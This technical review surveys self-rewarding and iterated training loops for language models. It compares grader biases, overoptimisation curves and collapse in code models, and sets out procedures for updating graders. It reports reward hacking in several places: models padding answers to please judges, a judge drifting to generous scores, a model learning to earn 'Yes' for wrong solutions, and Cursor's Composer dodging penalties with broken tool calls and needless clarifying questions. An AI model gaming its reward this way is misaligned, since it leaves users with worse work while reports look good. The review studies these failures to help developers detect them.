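The best-known design uses one model as both writer and grader. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 write four answers to each prompt and score each out of five. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train the model with DPO, and the retrained model wrote and graded the next batch. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step that trains the model to judge. In *CREAM* (2024), Wang, He and colleagues gave less weight to preferences when successive versions of the model disagreed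 about them.

Three studies used tasks that a program can check. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained models on their own verdicts about logic puzzles and compared the results with those from training on true answers. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, retrained code models on programs they had approved themselves. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, used a checker that makes no grading errors.

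### The experiments side by side

In the table, a round is one retraining of a model on graded outputs. The first of Yuan and colleagues' three "iterations" is ordinary fine-tuning on human-written examples, so only the other two count as rounds. Each series of win rates or accuracies starts with the score before the first round.

| Experiment | Model | Grader | Rounds | Evidence about the grader | Independent measure |
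|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2, 70B | The model itself, updated each round | 2 | Agreement with human rankings: 78.7, 80.4, 81.7% | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4: 9.9, 15.4, 20.4% |
| Self-rewarding baseline in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama 3, 8B | The model itself, updated each round | 4 | Agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs: 51.5% at the start, 53.0% at the end | Win rate adjusted for length: 25.5, 26.9, 30.4, 34.9, 35.5% |
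| Full method in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama 3, 8B | The model itself, updated each round and trained to judge in the first two | 4 | Average score for an unchanged model's answers: 4.1, then above 4.7 after two rounds | Win rate adjusted for length: 25.5, 27.9, 32.7, 35.5, 39.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 | The model's own probabilities, updated each round | 2 | Agreement between successive versions, used to weight the training | Second round: higher on all five benchmark tasks |
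| Qi and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4B | The model itself, updated each round | 3 | Wrong answers accepted: 42%, then 18% after one round | Accuracy: 31.0, 40.7, 43.3, 44.1% |
| Song and colleagues, self-gate | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | The model itself, updated each round | 5 | Always accepts the top-scoring quarter | Programming problems solved: 37.2% at the start, 12.2% at the end |
| Song and colleagues, compile gate | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | A Python compilation check, fixed | 5 | Accepts 89.8% in round five | Programming problems solved: 37.2% at the start, 9.8% at the end |
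| Strozzi | Qwen3, 4B | An exact checker, fixed | 2 | No errors, by design | Gain in tasks solved within eight attempts: 7.2 then 1.9 points (easy), 5.1 then 2.8 points (hard) |

The win rates are based on judgments by GPT-4, which took no part in the grading but is also a language model and tends to rate long answers higher. Tests with known answers are therefore stronger evidence. Apart from Llama 2, every model in the table has 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger current models may behave differently.

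These experiments show four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Gains level off when the independent score stops rising but stays above its starting point. Diversity falls when the model can reach fewer solutions even with many attempts, which can happen while its first attempts improve. A grader bias grows when outputs contain more and more of something the grader overrates. Collapse means the independent score drops far below its starting point.

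### What improved, and when the gains stopped

Yuan and colleagues doubled their model's win rate in two rounds, with gains of 5.4 points in the first and 5.1 in the second. They started with only 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model also became a slightly better judge, although they added no new judging examples to its training data. They suspect that getting better at following instructions in general helped it follow the judging instructions. Members of the team also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's.

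Two rounds were too few to show when such gains end. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports four rounds of the same method on the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with an added limit on length. The win rate rose by 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 and then only 0.6 points. The researchers thought the judge was limiting the model's progress, so they also had the model compare two of its own judgments of the same answer and pick the more accurate one. The preferred judgments became training examples for judging. With this addition, the fourth round still gained 4.0 points. The final win rate of 39.4 per cent was slightly above the 38.8 per cent of SPPO, a similar iterative method whose separate reward model had learned from a large set of human and GPT-4 data.

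It is less clear that better judging explains the advantage. Each judge chose the best and worst of seven answers, and its choices were checked against GPT-4's judgment. After two rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the specially trained judge 61.6 per cent of the time and with the ordinary self-rewarding judge 54.9 per cent. By the fourth round the figures were nearly equal, at 64.5 and 64.4 per cent. The judge training may have helped mainly by supplying better pairs early on. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, the two methods finished at 29.1 and 27.3 per cent, each with a margin of about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

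#### Self-grading against true answers

Qi and colleagues tested how much performance a self-training loop loses by relying on the model's own verdicts. In their puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out which. For each puzzle, Gemma 3 wrote eight answers and judged each one 16 times. An answer counted as correct if at least 60 per cent of the judgments approved it, and as wrong if at least 60 per cent rejected it. The researchers discarded the rest and trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The training puzzles had only two or three people, while the test puzzles had up to eight.

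The first round raised accuracy by 9.7 points, the second by 2.6 and the third by 0.8. The third gain depends on the choice of threshold. The published series uses the best of four thresholds at each later round, but keeping the threshold at 60 per cent throughout gives 42.5 per cent accuracy after the third round, slightly below the second. The standard deviation is about 2 points, so the safest reading is that progress stopped after two rounds.

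In a further test, Qi and colleagues used true answers instead of the model's verdicts for the third round, keeping the training method and puzzles the same. Accuracy rose from 43.3 to 52.6 per cent, so the model could still improve, but its own verdicts no longer provided useful information. For a developer whose loop has stalled, training on a small batch of verified answers is a good way to tell whether the verdicts or the model's capacity to learn is the limit.

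The grader improved in the first round. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the original model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones. After one round it accepted 31 and 9. The false-accept rate β fell from 0.42 (95 per cent interval, 0.29 to 0.56) to 0.18 (0.10 to 0.31), and false rejects fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, which is J in the analysis of GRPO, grew from 0.10 to 0.44. A version of Gemma with 1 billion parameters started with a J of 0.02, and a round of self-training improved its accuracy by only 0.6 points.

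With larger models, self-grading can come much closer to matching the results of training on true answers. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model criticised and revised its own failed attempts, then learned to prefer the revisions it judged correct. One round raised its accuracy from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent using true answers. The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. Three rounds of simple self-grading on a mixed set of reasoning problems raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 75.8 to 78.3 per cent.

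#### When an exact grader runs out of headroom

Strozzi's results show that gains can shrink without any grading error. The task was to infer a short text-processing program from two examples of its input and output. The model wrote programs, a checker tested them on further examples, and the model retrained on those that passed. Strozzi repeated this process in four independent runs. On the easier tasks, the average gain fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second, when one run's score fell. On the harder tasks, it fell from 5.1 to 2.8 points, and all four runs still improved.

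His explanation is that each round makes rare correct programs more common, which leaves fewer of them to find. The harder tasks had more room for improvement, and their gains lasted longer. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but a developer who sees shrinking gains shouldn't assume the grader is at fault. The news-summary model of Yi and colleagues also levelled off under a filter that used the true references.

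#### Using disagreement to filter noise

Wang and colleagues report that gains from self-rewarding may fade after several rounds in models of around 7 billion parameters. They suspect that bias builds up in the grader, partly because the method forces a choice even between two equally good answers, and the next model then learns that arbitrary preference as if one answer were better.

CREAM has the current model and its predecessor rank the same answers, and it calculates a consistency rate C from how closely the two rankings agree. The DPO part of the training loss becomes

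C × (loss for the pair) + (1 − C) × (loss for the pair in reverse order)

If C is 1, this is ordinary DPO. If C is 0.5, the two orders count equally, so training favours neither answer. With Llama 3, the second round of plain self-rewarding lowered scores on four of five benchmark tasks, while CREAM's second round raised scores on all five.

This reduces the effect of unstable judgments without needing a second grader, but it doesn't protect against a stable error. If both versions of the model prefer the same kind of wrong answer, their rankings agree, C is high, and the loop trains on the error at full strength.

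### Better first answers, fewer alternatives

After training, a model can solve more problems on its first attempt but fewer in total. Researchers test for this by giving the model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once.

| Experiment | Attempts per problem | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strozzi, easier tasks | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
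| Strozzi, easier tasks | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Strozzi, harder tasks | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Strozzi, harder tasks | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| Qi and colleagues, puzzles | 1 | 31.0% | 44.1% |
| Qi and colleagues, puzzles | 32 | 78.0% | 78.8% |

Strozzi's trained model did better than the original with eight attempts but worse with 64, in all four runs and on both sets of tasks. Training had concentrated the model's probability on fewer solutions. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, self-training barely changed the number of puzzles the model could solve in 32 attempts. It made good answers easier to find without losing others, but added almost no new ones.

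The loss is easy to overlook in the training data. In Strozzi's run, the number of different correct programs collected for each solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, while the model solved fewer problems within 64 attempts. Developers therefore can't judge how varied the next model will be by counting distinct accepted outputs. A better check is to keep a fixed set of problems and measure how many the model solves, given many attempts at each, before and after each round.

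Users who see only one answer may never notice the narrowing. It matters more for self-training, because the model can learn only from correct answers it produces. Later rounds can't reinforce a solution that has become too rare to sample.

### Longer answers and more generous scores

Length is the clearest case of a growing bias. As Yuan and colleagues retrained their model, its average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. They noted that length may partly explain the model's higher win rates.

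The same two rounds look worse on tests that reward only the right answer. Scores fell in both rounds on four of the five benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues report in detail. The model went from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent on school mathematics, from 35.5 to 31.9 on factual questions, from 57.5 to 53.1 on science questions and from 85.0 to 83.3 on common-sense sentence completion. The fifth, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 69 per cent. Yuan and colleagues attribute these small declines to training prompts that had little to do with the skills tested, which is plausible. Even so, the improvement was in how the model answered open-ended requests, and the win rate alone would not have shown the losses on these benchmarks.

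A simple rule can control length without changing the grader. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* treats answers with similar high scores as equally good, then uses the shortest of them as the preferred answer and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. For example, if the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 0.4 of that range, the preferred answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.2, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring 3.8 or less.

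With this rule, answers averaged 1,943 characters before the first round and 2,003 after the fourth. When the researchers switched it off for the fourth round only, the average reached 2,212. In the self-rewarding baseline, switching the rule off for the final round raised the ordinary win rate from 35.4 to 36.1 per cent but lowered the length-adjusted one from 35.5 to 34.7, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary win rate would have kept the longer answers.

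The rule works because the developers already knew about the judge's bias toward long answers and could measure length. It doesn't remove that bias, so a gate using the same judge would still favour long answers.

#### A judge that learned to give high marks

Training the judge produced a second bias. Before the first round, the model gave answers from the original Llama 3 an average score of 4.1 out of 5. After two rounds of judge training, it gave answers from that same, unchanged Llama 3 an average above 4.7, so the rise reflects more lenient scoring rather than better answers.

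The cause was how the model compared its own judgments. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63 per cent of the time at first and 98 per cent one round later, by which point nearly every training example taught the judge to give higher marks. Its measured bias towards whichever judgment came first also rose, from 44 to 68 per cent. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they say persistent position bias was an obstacle to further progress in the third.

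Generous marks do limited harm when the loop only ranks answers to the same prompt, because adding half a point to every score doesn't change their order. They do more harm when scores bunch near the maximum and the judge can no longer separate good answers from better ones, which the researchers also observed. A loop that accepts answers above a fixed score is more vulnerable. If the cutoff were 4.5, many answers that used to be rejected would pass just because the judge had become more generous. A developer can catch this by having each new version of a grader score the same stored set of outputs.

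#### Fixed external reward models

A separate, fixed reward model does not become more generous during training, but it keeps its biases. The researchers replaced their self-judging model with Starling-RM-34B, which has 34 billion parameters and is much larger than the model being trained. After one round, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.6 per cent, below both the starting 25.5 per cent and the 27.9 per cent achieved by self-judging. They suggest that the reward model's preference for long answers may be the cause.

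With other reward models, training has remained useful for several rounds, as in SPPO's 38.8 per cent result. Yuan and colleagues also point to earlier work on Pairwise Cringe Optimization, in which repeated DPO with a fixed reward model did better than a single pass. Final scores like these can't show whether answers grew longer from round to round, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from style. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that when developers retrain the reward model each round, a bias can grow for several rounds before the retraining suppresses it.

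### Collapse in code models

In experiments by Song and colleagues, four code models got much worse under every kind of gate. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a gate selected 5,000 of them, and the model retrained on the selection. Some gates applied fixed rules, requiring that the code compile or that it be long enough without too much repetition. Two self-gates used the model's own probabilities. One compared the probabilities the model gave to "good" and "bad" as descriptions of each program, and kept the best-scoring quarter of 20,000 candidates. The other kept the programs with the lowest perplexity, meaning those the model could best predict.

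The table shows the share of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a set of programming exercises with thorough tests. For each model it gives the best result among the fixed gates and the best among the self-gates.

| Model | Start | Round five, no gate | Round five, best fixed gate | Round five, best self-gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
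| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model, but their results only partly support this. The self-gate did better than the fixed gates on three of the four models. On MBPP+, a second set of exercises, the same self-gates did worse than training with no gate on three of the four models. No single gate did best throughout.

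The timing also suggests that grading errors were not the main cause. Compounding errors should start small and grow, but much of the damage came in the first round. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 58.2 per cent of MBPP+ problems at the start. After one round it solved 26.7 per cent with no gate, 20.9 per cent with the good-or-bad self-gate and 4.5 per cent with the compile gate. Something common to all the runs, such as the prompts, the format of the training examples or the amount of training, probably caused much of the decline.

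Two further tests support the same conclusion. Adding 5 per cent fresh verified data to a loop with an execution filter did not help. The model kept 18 per cent of its original score, compared with 25 per cent without the fresh data. In the other test, the model kept 26 per cent of its original HumanEval score when a fifth of the compile gate's decisions were reversed at random, compared with 23 per cent when the gate worked properly, although the reversals should have lowered the score. These results came from single runs, and variation this large makes small differences between gates hard to interpret.

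The compile gate didn't check whether programs did the right thing. By the fifth round, 89.8 per cent of the Qwen programs that passed it also passed an execution test, but the model trained on them still solved few problems. Only 32.0 per cent of the programs chosen by the self-gate passed the execution test, against 33.4 per cent in the loop with no gate. These figures come from models with different training histories, so they don't directly compare accepted and rejected code. Still, the quarter of programs the self-gate selected was no more likely to run than unfiltered code from a similarly damaged model.

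Song and colleagues call this state a rubber stamp and prove its limiting case, in which a gate accepts everything the model is likely to write with the same probability. The accepted outputs then have the same mix as all the outputs, and training proceeds as if there were no gate. Acceptance rates may give little warning of this. The good-or-bad gate always accepted a quarter of candidates, however poor. With SantaCoder, the perplexity gate's acceptance rate rose from 16.7 to 23.5 per cent over five rounds while the model's MBPP+ score fell from 14.3 to 3.2 per cent.

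Filtering code by running it doesn't usually cause collapse. Zhou and colleagues' video-game model, for example, improved over three rounds under the strict launch filter, with training examples in the same form as the test tasks. Before judging a gate, a developer should run one round with verified correct outputs in the same format. If the model still gets worse, the training procedure needs fixing first, as it probably did in Rajput and colleagues' work, where a corrective loop degraded the student models.

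### Which runs could have detected a growing blind spot

Researchers can see a blind spot grow only if they test the current grader on the current model's wrong answers every round. Of the six studies in the main table, only that of Qi and colleagues had everything needed for this test. Its puzzles have exact answers, and the researchers measured β before and after the first round and found that it fell. They reported no comparable figures for the later rounds, where progress stopped and a rising β would have been most informative.

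Song and colleagues could detect only part of a blind spot, because their execution test exposes accepted programs that crash but misses those that run and give the wrong result. Strozzi's exact checker had no blind spot, but his measurements show where a weaker checker would have had one. With 64 attempts at each of the easier tasks, the original model found a program that fitted the two visible examples for 79.0 per cent of the tasks, but a correct program for only 68.0 per cent. A loop that checked only the visible examples would have trained on wrong programs for many of the tasks where the model found no correct one.

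The checks in the other three studies would have missed the problem. Yuan and colleagues tested each version of their judge on answers written by people. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested its judges on answers from people and from the original Llama 3. Both tests can show a general decline in judging, but neither includes the new kinds of error that later models might make. CREAM compares successive versions with each other, so an error they share counts as agreement. These studies reported no growing blind spot, but that is weak evidence that none grew.

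Two newer studies measure the grader more directly, although neither retrains a model in distinct rounds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracks how well a judge's verdicts match the truth during reinforcement learning, using a correlation that counts both kinds of grading error. This correlation fell as training went on, and it started lower for a weaker judge. When a second debater criticised the answer and the first replied, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without that extra turn.

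*JET* (2026) covers many more rounds, but it improves the programs that control an AI agent and does not change the model's weights. Over 40 rounds, the researchers compared the program each judge would pick with the best one available so far. A judge with fixed instructions failed to pick the best program in an average of 17 rounds. Given the same programs, a judge whose instructions changed during the search never missed the best one.

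That advantage shrank when the updated judge also guided the writing of new programs. It then missed the best program in an average of 8 rounds, while the fixed judge, choosing from the same programs, missed it in 18. The updated judge was less reliable on programs written under its own guidance than on those written under another judge's, so testing a grader on outputs from another grader's loop may overstate how well it will do in its own. The updated judge's remaining mistakes were small, however, and most of its benefit came from steering the search towards better programs.

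## How the model adapts to the grader, and when to update the grader

A grader is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from, and training a model on the grader's scores makes the model's outputs less like those. Retraining the grader on newer outputs can restore its accuracy. How well that works depends on who supplies the new labels, which outputs they cover, and whether the model's training starts over or continues from its latest version.

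### How adaptation works

Suppose the grader is a reward model trained on people's choices between customer-support answers of 50 to 300 words. In that range, longer answers were usually more complete, so the grader learned to give longer answers higher scores. At first, training makes the model's answers longer and better. Once they reach about 300 words, there is little left to add, but the score keeps rising with length because the grader's training data contained no 600-word answers that people disliked. Adding words is also easier than finding a missing fact, so most further gains in score come from padding.

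The model can adapt to the grader without understanding it, because the model produces many variations and training reinforces the ones that score well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use answer length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

Some of the rise in score is illusory even on familiar outputs. If a score is true quality plus random error, choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky errors. When both parts follow a normal distribution, the share of a rise in score that reflects real quality is

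variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variance of the grader's error is a quarter of the variance of quality, 80 per cent of the rise in score is real improvement in quality. Quality then improves more slowly than the score, and it falls only if the grader's errors get worse as the outputs change, as in the length example.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this effect by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score, the "gold" score, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. When they optimised a language model against each small grader, that grader's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

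If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model, the gold score gained through reinforcement learning follows

gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how much the grader's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the original model. Larger graders had a smaller β, so a developer could safely optimise further against them. A larger language model gained less from training, but its gain peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and that the pattern might not hold for models that could.

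*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and fit the same curve to them. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Combining graders helps more. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five graders on the same data from different random starting points and used the lowest of their five scores as the model's reward. When the model picked the best of many answers, this prevented overoptimisation, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. Reinforcement learning also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single grader, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance. Graders trained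 this way probably disagree most on unfamiliar outputs, so using the lowest score discourages the model from producing them. It doesn't protect against an error that all five graders learned from the same data.

How far a developer can safely optimise also depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified setting, the true gain is at most

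σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation can raise the grader's score but not the guaranteed limit on quality. Doubling the comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the data limit by less than 4 per cent.

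In the experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 simulated comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The proof assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to label without knowing anything about their quality, so labels aimed at the grader's current weaknesses might achieve more.

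### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its Composer model on the responses of real users. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, runs its test suites on the new version, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained, which the team says lowers the risk of overoptimisation. In live comparisons, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

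Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Suppose a successful edit earns 1 point and a failed one loses 1. Attempting a task with a 30 per cent chance of success then earns −0.4 on average, so any response with no penalty scores better. One such response was a broken tool call, as described earlier. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed this, but they fixed it by keeping broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

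The model's other way to avoid losing points was to ask a clarifying question. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The developers couldn't simply penalise questions, because asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. But the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing, so the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. The team caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

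Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempted exploit in effect becomes a bug report. This is partly right, because users supply new information in every cycle, whereas a fixed grader would keep giving the same trick the same high score. But an exploit is behaviour that the reward favours, so the reward alone can't be used to detect it. Engineers noticed the drop in editing only because they were also watching something other than the reward.

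Users can also report only what they notice, and most of their feedback reaches Cursor within an hour of an edit. Code with a hidden security flaw may stay in a project for months, and the loop could count it as a success. The team says that increasing the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want, but an audit has to check whether it does. At this release rate, a weekly audit would cover more than 30 versions, so automatic monitoring has to catch sudden changes between audits.

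### Four rounds with fresh labels

Gao and colleagues also predicted what would happen if a developer periodically trained a new grader on fresh labels. If the model covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new grader for each, the formula becomes

gain = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This equals k times the gain from one stage of length d/k, so every stage should help as much as the first. The prediction assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances covered in successive stages add up.

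In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such stages, which they call iterations. In each iteration, the current model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for people, chose the better answer in each pair. A new grader learned from these choices, and the model then trained against that grader for 6,000 steps. The model had 410 million parameters, and the grader had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Almost every configuration ran with eight random seeds.

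The researchers compared three decisions. In the table, the base model is the version fine-tuned on example answers before any reinforcement learning.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to use | All labels so far, a fixed-size sample from every iteration, or only the newest | Pooling all labels worked best; sampling was slightly better than using only the newest |
| Which grader to train against | The newest, or a combination of all graders so far | Combining made little difference with small graders but helped with larger ones |
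| Where the model starts | The base model, the latest model, or a blend of earlier and later weights | Restarting from the base model was the most reliable |

In the first iteration, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth iteration, the gold scores of models restarted from the base model stayed above zero even at the same divergence, and the grader's scores were much closer to the gold scores. Contrary to the simple prediction, the gains shrank after three iterations for most methods. Some overoptimisation remained whichever options the researchers chose.

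When each iteration continued training from the latest model, earlier damage persisted. The models overoptimised again in the second iteration, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that used the same sampling of labels but restarted from the base improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to lost variety, because after long optimisation the model produces few alternatives for a better grader to reward. Blending the weights gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the most badly overoptimised runs.

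Part of the advantage of pooling comes from having more data. By the fourth iteration, the pooled grader had learned from 4,000 comparisons and the newest-only grader from 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that graders learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The first grader may therefore have been unusually weak, which would make the early gains from retraining look larger than they would in a loop with more comparisons per iteration.

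The models were also tiny, and the simulated labeller never changed its standard. The experiment shows what fresh, reliable labels can do, but not that a grader's own verdicts can repair it.

This process also has no general guarantee of converging. Wolf and colleagues connect it to performative prediction. The proof there that retraining converges to a stable point requires that small changes in the grader cause only small changes in the outputs, a condition that reinforcement learning often violates.

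### Training the grader and the model together

A developer can also update the grader at every training step. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) tested this on mathematics problems with known answers. At each step, the model writes 16 answers to a problem, and a grader scores them by comparing them with the reference answer. The model learns from these scores, and then the grader learns from a pair of answers, one right and one wrong.

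A rule-based checker selects the right answer in the pair from the model's answers. In a test, 96 per cent of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 per cent of all correct answers. A language model creates the wrong answer by altering the right one, and the checker confirms that the result no longer matches the reference. These pairs give the grader new examples at every step without relying on its own verdicts.

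The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed grader | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Grader updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed grader, the Qwen model's training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while its test accuracy collapsed. Updating the grader prevented this, but using the checker alone worked almost as well, so most of the benefit on these problems came from having a reliable outside check.

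The fixed grader had scored 89.4 per cent on a benchmark of grading accuracy, and the updated grader stayed around 89.7 per cent throughout training. The two graders had nearly identical accuracy on stored answers but led to very different models.

A fixed grader doesn't always fail this quickly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose scores closely match the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 training steps, its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy, and the gap showed no sign of widening. This is encouraging, but the run may have been too short to show a failure, since Cooper's fixed grader also failed only after step 100 and the amount of training in a step varies between experiments.

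#### Sharing weights

Training one model to both generate and grade answers adds another risk. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, compare them and repair failed ones. Software tests supplied the rewards, so the model had no learned grader to exploit. In the sixth iteration, 69.6 per cent of its training attempts passed, up from 59.3 per cent in the first.

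After five iterations, a model trained to write, repair and compare programs fell from 79.6 to 77.1 per cent on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. A version trained only to write programs improved temporarily, then returned to 79.6 per cent. The combined training moved the model about 34 times as far from its starting point as the writing-only training did, measured by KL divergence. The HumanEval gap is about four problems in a single run, so the evidence for drift is stronger than the evidence for lost ability. Most of the extra training taught repair and very little taught comparison, so the experiment is better evidence about mixing tasks than about judging. Using separate weights for the grader would avoid this source of drift.

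#### Correction, cycles and drift

Joint training can correct errors when reliable labels cover the model's new behaviour, as they do in Cooper. But if the grader learns only from recent examples, old errors could return. Suppose the model learns to pad its answers, and new labels teach the grader to penalise padding. The model then switches to flattery, and the next labels teach the grader to penalise that. By then the grader's training data no longer includes padding, so the model can go back to it. Keeping old labels is the obvious defence. Wolf and colleagues considered whether overoptimisation might recur, but in their experiments it mostly shrank.

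Without outside labels, both the model and the grader can drift. Suppose the ideal length of a summary is 0 on some scale. The model starts at 0, and the grader gives its highest score to 1. In each round, the model moves halfway towards the grader, and then the grader, which learns from the model's outputs, moves a quarter of the way towards the model. Both converge to 0.8.

Now suppose outside labels also pull the grader a tenth of the way back to 0 each round. The model still drifts at first, reaching about 0.66, but it falls to 0.40 after ten rounds and keeps approaching the ideal. In both cases the model and the grader end up close to each other, so the developer can't tell from their agreement whether they are right.

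This kind of drift has appeared in experiments without true labels. *Co-RL* (2026) describes a method that treats a model's most common answer as correct. As training continued, the method reinforced wrong majority answers, and accuracy collapsed. When a Qwen model and a Llama model supplied each other's rewards instead, training stayed stable and final accuracy on a mathematics test was about 22 percentage points higher. Different models catch some of each other's mistakes but can still reinforce the ones they share.

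*CoVerRL* (2026) adds a verifier meant to filter out wrong majority answers, then trains the generator and the verifier on the remaining answers. This can improve both at first. But if the verifier accepts a wrong majority answer, that answer becomes a training label for both roles.

A few outside labels can keep a model trained on its own evaluations from losing accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), such a model eventually learned to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions, and its accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer on 1 per cent of prompts prevented the drop.

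True answers are scarcer outside mathematics. *CoRe* (2026), a method for video generators, uses human-preferred real videos as a fixed reference and updates the grader 5 to 10 times for each generator update. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that external human preferences remain necessary because a model and a grader that adapt to each other may settle on a form of cheating that is harder to detect.

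### A procedure for updating the grader

#### Deciding when to update

A sudden rise in the grader's score can be a warning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that Meta built for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reward models compared each release's answers with those of the previous version. They preferred version 12 in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on prompts from user traffic, but in only 43.7 per cent on internal prompts. In a live test of version 12, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent.

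The team now treats a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a sign of overoptimisation. It also aims to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65 per cent, ideally around 60. The exact threshold is based mainly on one failure among eight public releases, so other developers should set their own. Engagement is a commercial goal and an imperfect measure of whether an answer was good for the user.

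A developer should update the grader when its scores start to diverge from an independent measure, when β rises in an audit, or when the model's outputs change noticeably in length, format or subject. Waiting for a fixed date risks training for many steps on a grader that has already failed.

#### Choosing what to label

New labels should come from the latest model's outputs, because older outputs won't contain its new errors. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of which outputs to label can matter. A 9-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small variants of the grader predicted which answer in each pair people would prefer. The researchers then requested a label for the pair on which the variants disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a conventional one that used 200,000 labels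 on answers from the original model.

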